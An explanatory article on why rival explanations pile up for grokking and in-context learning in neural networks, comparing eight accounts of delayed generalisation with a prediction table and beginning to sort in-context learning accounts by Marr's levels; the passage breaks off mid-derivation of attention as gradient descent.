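# Rival explanations of a single deep learning phenomenon: why they accumulate and how to test between them

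## Grokking, in-context learning and the accumulation of explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. In deep learning, a program sets these weights by feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers can write down each step of this procedure exactly, but trained networks still behave in ways that nobody had derived from it. When such a behaviour is surprising and reproducible, researchers treat it as a phenomenon that needs an explanation.

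Grokking and in-context learning have attracted unusually many explanations. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on unseen data only much later. In-context learning is when a language model (a network trained to predict how a text continues) does a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Most of the explanations came after the basic observations had been reported, and most fit them. Researchers have abandoned few of these explanations.

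### A grokking run, step by step

Training loss and test accuracy are two measures of progress in training. Training loss is the average penalty for errors on the training examples. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so it is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Test accuracy is the share of right answers on examples kept out of training. In ordinary large-scale training, the two improve roughly together.

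In a grokking run, the network fits the training data long before it does well on test data. The opening example in *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) runs for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Within the first 1,000, the training loss falls almost to zero and the network answers nearly every training example correctly, while test accuracy stays low. Nothing visible happens between about epochs 1,000 and 4,000. Then test accuracy starts to climb, and it settles at a high level somewhere between epochs 4,000 and 8,000. The flat stretch is puzzling because a training loss already near zero should drive almost no further change in the network.

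The first report, *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), had a longer delay. It trained small networks to fill in the blanks of operation tables, such as division modulo 97, in which results wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. A network trained on half of the division table nearly mastered that half in under 1,000 updates, but it showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000 and needed close to a million to do equally well on the other half. Its loss on the unseen half rose from about update 100 until about update 100,000. The delay also depended on the amount of data. With the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network saw 25 to 30% of the entries, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data the delay mostly vanished.

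Many explanations depend on the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the parameters equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps this number small. In its textbook form, training minimises L(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where L is the training loss, ‖θ‖ the weight norm and λ the strength of the penalty. The variant common in grokking experiments shrinks each weight directly by a fixed fraction at every update. At the usual settings that fraction is a thousandth, so a weight that the data do not maintain loses half its size in about 700 updates. Weight decay can therefore keep changing the weights after the training loss has reached its floor. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other interventions they tried. Their million-update run, however, used no weight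 decay.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a network during this plateau. Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay of strength 1. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, and it generalised after around 10,000. They worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It represents each number a as an angle of 2πka/113 on a circle, and combines the angles of a and b into the angle of their sum. It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest only when c is correct. The network does this for five values of k at once, and the five scores reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

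Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could track how it formed during training. The network memorised the training data until epoch 1,400. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circular mechanism formed and the weight norm declined, while training and test loss stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed the memorised solution, the weight norm dropped sharply, and test performance finally jumped. At least in this network, the mechanism was developing steadily during the apparent standstill.

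### An in-context learning prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it largely by writing prompts. One prompt began with a human-written definition of an invented word, "whatpu" (a small, furry animal native to Tanzania), and a human-written sentence about travellers in Africa who saw some whatpus. The prompt then defined another invented word, "farduddle", as jumping up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence containing it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

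The model's weights stayed fixed while it processed the text from left to right and predicted a continuation, so no training took place between the question and the answer. Brown and colleagues called a prompt few-shot if it contained several worked examples (typically 10 to 100), one-shot if it contained a single example, and zero-shot if it contained only an instruction. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance did, so larger models benefited more from the examples.

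It was an open question from the start whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it saw during training, and Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms were meant "to remain agnostic" on this. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases in which the model seems to be learning something new. Two researchers can therefore both offer explanations of "in-context learning" while explaining different things.

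GPT-3 and the grokking networks above are transformers, and much of the argument about both concerns their attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, then adds the weighted average of the information stored there to the current position. Training can give a head a recognisable job, as in a well-known two-layer case diagrammed in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A head in the first layer marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that came before it. A head in the second layer, the induction head, uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. When "whatpu" appears a second time, this circuit makes the model more likely to predict the words that followed it the first time.

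### Explanations, post-hoc explanations and rivals

An explanation here is a claim that something in the data, the network or the training procedure causes a behaviour, so that changing the cause would change the behaviour. "Grokking happens because the weights start too large and shrink slowly" is an explanation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) propose another in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, that delayed generalisation can arise in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity. They reported grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neural network, which is a problem for any account that requires features specific to neural networks.

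*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm, and uses this mismatch to explain the effects of dataset size and weight decay. The explanation of these effects is post hoc, because Power and colleagues had published both nine months earlier. Its agreement with them is weaker support than it looks, since an explanation that did not fit them would not have been published. The explanation may still be right, and Liu and colleagues also used it to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where grokking had not normally occurred.

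Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) show how weak such support can be with a parody in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They rounded every weight of a grokking network to a whole number and counted the primes throughout training. Averaged over ten runs, the count rose along with test accuracy. It rose because the weights start near zero, neither 0 nor 1 is prime, and the weights grow later in training. The prime count is therefore a proxy for weight size, though one could invent a story about hidden arithmetic symmetries that favour prime weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that an explanation based on weight size itself might not offer much broader insight either, which bears on several serious proposals.

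Two explanations of the same phenomenon are rivals if they predict different outcomes for at least one possible experiment. The flat stretch of a grokking run, before test accuracy jumps, has two such explanations. On an early view, which Nanda and colleagues credit to Beren Millidge, the updates wander at random among the weight settings that fit the training data until they land on one that generalises. Nanda and colleagues think instead that the general mechanism grows throughout. If they are right, some trace of the final mechanism must strengthen steadily before test accuracy rises, which there is no reason to expect if the updates wander at random. In their network, the loss computed from only the five frequencies used by the finished model began to fall before the ordinary test loss did. This is good evidence against random wandering in that network. However, the five frequencies came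 from the finished model, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict in advance when the jump will happen.

Many pairs of explanations that look like rivals are compatible. Some researchers say that a network generalises once its internal representation of the numbers becomes orderly, and others say that it generalises once it reaches a low-complexity solution. Bertolotti and Cazzola point out that orderly representations generally count as less complex, so the first claim may be a special case of the second.

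### Toy settings and ablation

A toy setting is a small model trained on a simple artificial task, chosen because researchers can analyse it completely. Addition modulo 113 is the standard example. It has only 12,769 possible questions, so the test set can contain every one that the network did not train on, which makes the meaning of "unseen data" unambiguous. Power and colleagues used a transformer with about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings, the tables that turn symbols into vectors. GPT-3 had more than 400,000 times as many. Power and colleagues recommended such tasks partly because anyone with a single graphics processor can reproduce the experiments quickly.

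Small size also makes it practical to ablate a component, which means switching it off or removing its contribution to see what the network can no longer do. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose significantly. When they kept the five and removed all the others, the loss fell by 70%, so the others had been interfering slightly. They also deleted the ten directions that carry the mechanism (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the signals that feed the output layer. The loss went to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

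Setting a component to zero can push the network into a state that never occurred in training, so experimenters often replace the component with its average value instead. Nanda and colleagues tried both methods on a connection that they believed to be unimportant. Accuracy did not change either way, and the loss rose from 0.00000024 to about 0.0000009 with zeros and 0.0000007 with averages. The two methods agreed in this case but may not in larger models, so researchers can disagree about what a component does because they removed it in different ways.

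### The size of the literature

Jeffares and van der Schaar measured interest in such phenomena at the three main machine learning conferences of 2024 by counting the accepted main-track papers whose text contained at least one of three exact phrases. The phrases were "grokking", "double descent" (test error that falls, rises and falls again as a network gets bigger) and "lottery ticket" (the hypothesis that a large untrained network contains a small part which, trained alone, would do as well as the whole). They found 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR.

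Many of these 389 papers may do no more than mention a phenomenon, and in-context learning was not among the search phrases. For grokking alone, Bertolotti and Cazzola looked for articles that cite the 2022 report and have "grokking" in their title or abstract. They found 241, judged 45 relevant enough to review, and sorted the proposed causes under eleven headings. They conclude that no single mechanism fully explains grokking and that the mechanisms "are not mutually exclusive". In-context learning also has several proposed explanations. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026) lists gradient descent, kernel regression (a weighted average over similar examples) and algorithm selection as accounts of what a transformer does with its prompt, and does not choose between them.

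Explanations accumulate partly because these phenomena are easy to study. Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that the work needs little computing power or insider knowledge, so newcomers can contribute, and they consider this a virtue. They also find "limited effort to compare and contrast different perspectives", and these two facts together are enough for explanations to pile up. A twelfth explanation of grokking takes little work to propose, while testing it against the other eleven takes much longer and may not produce anything new to name.

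### The order of the work

Deciding between explanations starts with stating each one in the same form, including its proposed cause, how to measure that cause, and the training conditions under which it is supposed to operate. The next step is to check that the explanations conflict, because no experiment can separate two that make all the same predictions. The existing evidence can then be weighed, though much of it is cited for more than one explanation. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that networks with smaller starting weights grok sooner, and that supporters of the weight-norm, low-complexity and lazy-training accounts (the last attributes grokking to an early stage in which the network's internal features hardly change) all cite this as evidence.

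Researchers then have to find a setting in which the remaining explanations predict different results, which may not be a setting where anyone proposed them. They also have to design an experiment that changes one supposed cause while holding the other fixed. Shrinking the initial weights doesn't do this, because it lowers the weight norm and shortens the lazy stage at the same time.

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks do not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning any pressure towards simpler solutions. Power and colleagues' network did grok without weight decay, which, taken at face value, refutes the claim that weight decay is necessary. A defender of the weight-norm account could reply that Power and colleagues allowed a million updates, 25 times the length of Nanda and colleagues' standard run, or that instabilities in the training algorithm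 can act as a hidden regulariser, as some researchers hold. Such a defence is legitimate only if it predicts something further, for example that the weight norm falls before generalisation even in runs where nothing explicitly pushes it down.

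## Stating the explanations of grokking so that they can be compared

Explanations of grokking use such different terms that it is hard to tell from the papers alone whether they conflict. One concerns the size of the weights, another rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic, and another how tidily a network arranges numbers internally. Comparing them requires four things from each: the variable that causes the delay, the steps from that variable to late generalisation, the observations its proponents started from, and the predicted effect of changing the weight decay, the initial weight scale (the size of the weights before training) or the amount of training data. Bertolotti and Cazzola name these three settings as the main influences on the length of the delay. Eight explanations fit this form, some better than others.

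### Weight norm

To get a loss that depends on the weight norm alone, Liu and colleagues train a network at each norm w, rescaling its weights back to w after every update, and record its final training and test loss. Plotted against w, the training loss is L-shaped, high while the weights are too small to fit the data and then flat near zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at some norm w_c. Above w_c, a network can fit the training data perfectly and still fail on other data.

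This "LU mechanism" produces a delay when the network starts with a norm w₀ above w_c. Training quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, after which only weight decay still acts. With strength λ, it shrinks the norm as w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−λt), so the network reaches w_c after a time

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / λ.

The delay is therefore inversely proportional to weight decay but grows only with the logarithm of the starting norm. At the usual settings, each doubling of the starting norm adds about 700 updates to the delay, or about 7,000 if weight decay is cut tenfold. A network that starts below w_c should generalise promptly whatever the weight decay. More data widens the valley of the U and so shortens the delay. Below some critical amount of data, no norm lets the network generalise.

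Liu and colleagues started from the effects of data and weight decay that Power and colleagues had reported, then checked their own formula. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the inverse relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude of weight decay. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it held only between about 0.1 and 1, and with very low weight decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts. Their molecule network, initialised at three times the standard scale, grokked with no weight decay, where the formula predicts an infinite wait. Liu and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a hidden regulariser, which they do not identify.

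### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy-to-rich account, the causal variable is how far the network's features move during training. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, write the lazy network as

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J₀(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the initial weights and J₀ for the derivatives of the outputs with respect to each weight, computed at the start. Only θ changes, so the network behaves like a linear model on features that its random starting point has already settled. Such a model can often fit a small training set and still be useless on new data. Generalisation has to wait until the weights have moved far enough for the approximation to fail and the features to change.

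Large starting weights prolong the lazy stage because they make the network's output more sensitive to small weight changes. Multiplying the output by 100 means each weight needs to move only a hundredth as far to correct a given error, so the network fits its training data before its features have changed noticeably.

The account has two versions, which differ on the role of weight decay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. According to Leon's (2026) summary of their argument in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, the delay depends on how fast the features change and how well the initial features suit the task. The delay also requires a moderate amount of data, enough for the network to learn useful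 features eventually but not so much that it can't fit the training set without them.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, rely on weight decay to end the lazy stage. Bertolotti and Cazzola give the length of that stage, under specific conditions, as proportional to

log(α) / λ,

where α is the initial weight scale. Apart from the symbols, this is the formula of the LU mechanism. In both cases weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially and something happens once they are small enough. For Liu and colleagues the network arrives where good solutions are common, and for Lyu and colleagues its features start to move. An experimenter who varies only weight decay and initial scale, and records only the delay, will get the same curve from either cause.

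The mathematical support is also weaker than the word "provably" suggests. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that Lyu and colleagues prove a sharp transition between the two regimes, but guarantee only that training reaches a point that meets certain necessary conditions for an optimum. A network at such a point may not generalise.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, consider two circuits inside one network, where a circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job. One circuit memorises the training examples and the other implements the general rule. The causal variable is their relative efficiency. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, describe the measure as the ratio

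efficiency = ‖logits‖ / ‖θ‖.

Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to the possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. A larger logit for the right answer lowers the training loss, while weight decay penalises large weights. Suppose that the memorising circuit needs a weight norm of 10 to give the right answer a certain logit and the general circuit needs a norm of 5. The penalty λ‖θ‖² is then 100λ for the first and 25λ for the second. Both circuits answer every training question correctly, but training can still lower the sum of loss and penalty by shifting from the memorising circuit to the general one. Generalisation comes late because the memorising circuit forms faster.

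In this explanation, weight decay, or something with the same effect, is needed to push the network from the memorising circuit to the general one. The amount of data matters because the memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so it needs more weight as the training set grows, while the general circuit needs the same weight however many examples it covers. Varma and colleagues also described two other behaviours, ungrokking and semi-grokking, which matter for judging how well supported the explanation is. The initial weight scale has no clear role, since the explanation concerns how much weight the circuits need once they exist.

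The efficiency and LU accounts are easy to confuse because both involve the weight norm. In the LU account, the norm of the whole network has to fall to a suitable value, whereas in the efficiency account the total matters less than how large a logit each circuit produces for its share of the norm.

### Falling complexity

Miller and colleagues propose that a grokking network starts with high error and high complexity, moves quickly to low error with high complexity, and then, under a regulariser such as weight decay, gradually moves to low error with low complexity. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that Miller and colleagues supported this with evidence that networks failed to generalise without weight decay and that smaller starting weights shortened the delay before generalisation.

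DeMoss and colleagues supply the measure of complexity that this account needs. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of N ones has a very short program, while a random string of length N needs a program about as long as itself. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, but the size of any compressed file is an upper limit on it. Raw network weights compress badly because they contain a lot of noise left over from initialisation. The researchers therefore blur the weights as much as they can while keeping the change in training loss below a set tolerance, then compress the result. This gives compression 30 to 40 times better than naive methods. On small arithmetic tasks, the measured complexity rose while networks memorised and fell as they generalised. In networks without regularisation, it stayed high and they never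 generalised.

The rise and fall in complexity is weaker evidence for a cause than it may appear, because a network that replaces a lookup table with a rule becomes simpler whatever the cause, and nearly all the other explanations predict the same curve. An intervention is more informative. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that DeMoss and colleagues shortened the delay by penalising complexity directly.

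DeMoss and colleagues also give weight decay a more modest role than Liu and colleagues do. In a simplified model, a single weight can hold log(s/δ) units of information, where s is its largest permitted size and δ is the smallest difference in its value that matters. Weight decay reduces s. Adding random noise to the weights during training increases δ, which should also push the network towards simplicity without requiring smaller weights. DeMoss and colleagues think the weight norm is an inadequate measure of complexity because a small weight can still hold a lot of fine detail.

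More data should help on this account too, because a lookup table is as complex as the data it stores. DeMoss and colleagues connect complexity to test error through a standard bound on the gap between training and test error, which tightens as the network gets simpler or the number of examples grows. The bound limits how badly a finished network can do on new data. It has no time variable, so it cannot be used to predict when the network will improve. That timing has to come from whatever lowers the complexity.

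### Good representations

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the Omnigrok group, attributes grokking to the arrangement of the embeddings. It starts from the observation that networks learning addition generalised only once the embedded numbers had formed an orderly pattern.

*Omnigrok* turns this idea into a mechanism. If the embeddings place the numbers in order, the later layers have on the order of p cases to tell apart, where p is the base of the addition. If the placement is random, they have on the order of p², about a hundred times as many when p is 113. Liu and colleagues vary the arrangement with a "messiness" value m, which is 0 for numbers laid out along a line and 1 for random positions. Once the network fits its training data, m has little effect on the training loss but a large effect on the test loss. Training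 pulls the embeddings towards order, but so weakly that it takes a long time.

The predictions resemble those of the LU mechanism because Liu and colleagues build one explanation on the other. Their formula for the waiting time again has weight decay in the denominator. An initial weight scale that suits messy embeddings is too large for orderly ones, so a network initialized in the ordinary way has to shrink its weights. In their toy addition problem, training reaches the general solution with 45 or 55 training examples, sooner with 55, but never with 25 or 35.

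Unlike the weight norm alone, this account explains why arithmetic groks dramatically at ordinary settings and image recognition does not. Pixels are already a fairly good representation of a handwritten digit, so a network can do well on new images without changing that representation much.

### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) look for the cause of grokking in the training algorithm. Most grokking experiments use an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so even tiny gradients can produce large steps. Very late in training, they saw the norm of the last layer cycle between stable and unstable periods. In runs without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost only at the start of such a cycle.

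In the slingshot explanation, as Bertolotti and Cazzola describe it, the training loss keeps falling as long as the last layer grows. The growth continues until the loss surface around the weights curves so steeply that an update overshoots. The loss then spikes and the weights land in a different region, where the network sometimes generalises. Weight decay makes the slingshots disappear, presumably because it prevents the unchecked growth that causes them.

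This makes the account narrower than the others. It applies to adaptive optimisers and to training without explicit regularisation, where the weight-norm account is weakest. It implies little about the initial scale or the amount of data.

### Softmax failure

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, propose one cause for the delay and a related one for the runs that never generalise. Both come from the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of answer c, the softmax gives it the probability

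e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Once a network answers every training question correctly, multiplying all its logits by 2 lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. In a simple network of L layers, multiplying the weights by c multiplies the logits by c^L, so a network can take this route just by growing. They found that after memorisation the updates lined up closely with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean the same direction). Training then mostly makes the network more confident in answers that it already gives, which leaves little of each update for learning the rule.

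If the logits keep growing, the arithmetic fails. A 32-bit floating-point number carries 24 binary digits, so adding something much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Programmers call this absorption. A right answer whose logit leads another by 17 makes that other answer's term smaller by a factor of e^(−17), or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the computer loses it in the sum. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the sum equals the right answer's term:

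Σ_k e^(z_k) = e^(z_y) in the computer's arithmetic,

where y is the right answer. The computed probability is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient for the right answer (its probability minus 1) is also 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. With 64-bit numbers the lead has to reach about 37, so collapse comes later.

They started from the puzzle that networks without weight decay can grok on large training sets but not on small ones. A small training set is easier to memorise, so the logits grow out of control and collapse comes sooner. With 40% of the addition table modulo 113 and 32-bit arithmetic, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise before the collapse stopped it.

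Weight decay helps because it opposes the direction in which naïve loss minimisation pushes the weights. Generalisation still comes late because the reduction in training loss at first outweighs the penalty for larger weights. Larger initial weights produce larger logits and therefore earlier softmax collapse. Squared error penalises logits that overshoot their targets, so the account predicts no runaway growth under that loss, which would explain why other groups had seen shallow networks grok under squared error without weight decay. The account requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights, and in a test against the weight-norm account, Prieto and colleagues report grokking with a modified softmax while the weights grew.

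Prieto and colleagues suggest that a slingshot may prevent full collapse in some unregularised networks. If so, the slingshot and collapse accounts describe parts of one process.

### Unequal convergence rates

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai, 2024) explains grokking without a switch from memorising to understanding. It analyses a simple linear model whose training and test losses both fall throughout, the training loss much faster. If success is defined by a threshold, the model reaches it on the training data long before it does on new data. A linear model has no features to learn and no circuits to swap, so if this counts as grokking, explanations that require feature learning or a change of circuits cannot cover every case.

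The proof by Xu and colleagues shows the mechanism most clearly. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(t) − ηλθ(t),

where g is the gradient of the training error. That gradient is always a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. A model with more weights than examples therefore has directions in which g is exactly zero, whatever the current weights are. Along these directions only the last term acts, and the weights shrink by the factor (1 − ηλ) at each step. Reducing them k-fold takes about ln(k)/(ηλ) steps. Meanwhile the training error, which does not depend on these directions, can vanish quickly. Errors on new examples persist until the leftover random weights have decayed.

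This is again a logarithm divided by the weight decay λ, but the model has no representations to organise. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and a large enough feature space, the gap between fitting and generalising can be made arbitrarily long by making λ small enough. In their experiments with non-linear networks, the gap depended on the training settings in the same qualitative way.

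The lazy-to-rich account overlaps with this one, since a lazy network is approximately a linear model. Jiang and colleagues show that each component of a lazy network's training error shrinks at its own rate, and the slowest components can keep the network lazy for a long time.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) shows a long delay before generalisation in a linear classifier trained without weight decay. The classifier is trained on N points from two clouds that differ along one axis and are noisy along d others. If d/N is below one half, it eventually generalises perfectly. Above one half, the training points can almost surely be separated by their noise alone, so the classifier learns to do that and never generalises fully. Just below one half, it follows this noise-based solution for an arbitrarily long time before leaving it. Adding data lowers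 d/N, so the delay shrinks and then disappears.

### What the 2026 survey gets right and wrong

Bertolotti and Cazzola found 241 articles through the Semantic Scholar database, then removed some as irrelevant based on their abstracts and others after skimming the text. They kept 45 and followed their references to add related work. The result is a useful guide to the literature, but its attributions need checking.

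Under "numerical stability", the survey names Beck and colleagues as the source of the softmax account, including naïve loss minimisation and a repaired softmax. Both ideas are in the paper by Prieto and colleagues, which is missing from the survey's reference list, and Beck and colleagues propose neither. They cite Prieto and colleagues for the role of numerical precision and stress that their own model needs no such effect. The two titles differ only in their last two words, which probably explains the mix-up. The reference list also lacks the circuit-efficiency paper by Varma and colleagues, and the survey cites an article on selecting software tests as a study of grokking on parity. Its counts are therefore approximate. It lists about a dozen papers in which weight decay shortens the delay, eight in which generalisation happens without weight decay and three in which weight decay is necessary.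 Those three are *Omnigrok* and the papers by Miller and colleagues and DeMoss and colleagues, although *Omnigrok* also contains the molecule network that grokked without weight decay.

The survey concludes that the mechanisms are not mutually exclusive and combines them into one account. Lazy training leads the network to memorise, weight decay or slingshots then wear down the memorised solution, a modest starting norm makes this easier, and rounding errors may add to the delay. Leon similarly suggests that the accounts may describe one process at different levels. It is reasonable to say that the mechanisms could be compatible, but it does not follow that all of them operate in every run. The combined account also has enough components that one of them could explain almost any result.

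The table shows how each account predicts the delay will change. A dash means that the account makes no clear prediction. In the three columns after the names, the accounts make nearly the same predictions, so the best-known facts about grokking support almost all of them. The accounts differ on training without weight decay and on the changes in the last column, each of which acts on one proposed cause.

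| Explanation | Stronger weight decay | Larger initial weights | More training data | No weight decay | Change aimed at this cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm (LU) | Shorter delay | Longer | Shorter | No grokking from a large start, unless something else shrinks the weights | Hold the weight norm fixed |
| Lazy to rich | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | Grokking possible | Rescale the outputs and leave the weights alone |
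| Circuit efficiency | Shorter | – | Shorter | No grokking without another pressure on the norm | Alter the norm that one circuit needs for a given logit |
| Falling complexity | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | No grokking without another regulariser | Add noise to the weights |
| Good representations | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | Extremely slow, if at all | Supply orderly embeddings |
| Slingshots | Slingshots vanish | – | – | Grokking at slingshots only | Replace the adaptive optimiser |
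| Softmax failure | Shorter | Longer, or never | Shorter | Grokking possible if the softmax does not collapse | Raise the numerical precision |
| Unequal convergence rates | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | Grokking possible in some linear models | Speed up the slow directions |

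## Sorting the explanations of in-context learning by the question each answers

Explanations of in-context learning address several questions, whereas the grokking explanations all address roughly one, why generalisation comes late. *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (Liu, Tang and Huang, 2026) lists three lines of research, which hold that transformers average over possible tasks, that they simulate standard estimation algorithms, and that broad training data give rise to the ability. All three could be true of a single model, because its predictions could match those from averaging over tasks, it could compute them by running an estimation algorithm, and it could have learned that algorithm from broad data.

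The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that suits its task, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed can be explained at each level. It computes sums modulo 113, it does so by combining angles on a circle, and particular weights and neurons carry out that procedure. Another network could compute the same sums with a lookup table, so an explanation at one level does not determine the explanation at the next.

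Marr's levels describe a finished system. For a neural network, we can also ask why training produced that system rather than another. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature in a similar way, into work on what strategies a model follows, when it uses each, how its components implement them, and why it learns them.

### What the model computes

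In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that every training document has a latent concept, a hidden theme that governs what sort of word follows what. In biographies, for example, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. When a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads the model to "Polish".

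For a finite set of concepts c, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt).

Each concept makes its own prediction, and the prompt determines how much weight that prediction gets. Statisticians call the weighted average of these predictions the posterior predictive distribution. Suppose a model has learned two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and initially gives them equal probability. If each example is ten times as probable under the nationality concept, the odds in its favor are 10 to 1 after one example and 1,000 to 1 after three. The examples select a concept the model already has, so its parameters don't need to change.

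Prompts join examples in ways that ordinary text doesn't, such as jumping from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins destroy. Longer examples carry more information, so accuracy should rise with their length as well as their number. Xie and colleagues found both effects in networks they trained on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language with five concepts.

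The theory assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, so the type of network should make no difference, but in the experiments it did. In one comparison, a 16-layer transformer answered 85% of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM answered 96% despite a slightly higher loss on ordinary text. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention heads. Reordering the same four examples could also change a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

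"Bayesian" covers a family of explanations that differ in the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to tasks before any example arrives. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists versions based on topic modelling, on model selection, and on predictors that extend to kinds of function absent from training. Liu, Tang and Huang use a model without a prior, in which the language model picks the one parameter setting that makes the examples most probable. If three balls drawn from an urn of red and blue balls are all red, that rule gives a probability of 1 that the next is red, whereas averaging over all possible urns with equal weight gives 0.8. Both rules answer Marr's computational question, but they disagree when examples are few. Pretrained language models may follow neither rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate a property required of any Bayesian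 learner on exchangeable data, meaning observations whose order does not affect their joint probability.

### The procedure: gradient descent inside the network

Many procedures can produce the same prediction. To find out which one a transformer uses, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, turned to linear regression, where statisticians know the ideal answer exactly. Each prompt contained inputs x and labels y = w·x, with a fresh random w every time. If the entries of w have variance τ² and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the Bayesian estimate is

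ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X and y collect the inputs and labels and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². Whatever noise level and variance Akyürek and colleagues chose, the penalty that best matched their large transformer's predictions was the Bayesian one. They placed this result at Marr's computational level, and it leaves the procedure open.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Take the linear model y = Wx and measure its error on the N examples in the prompt by

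L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

A gradient step of size η, starting from W = 0, gives

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ,

so the updated model's prediction for a new input x_q is

ΔW x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q).

An attention head works with three kinds of vector: a query q from the current position, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each position it looks at. A linear head, which leaves out the usual softmax, outputs

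Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q).

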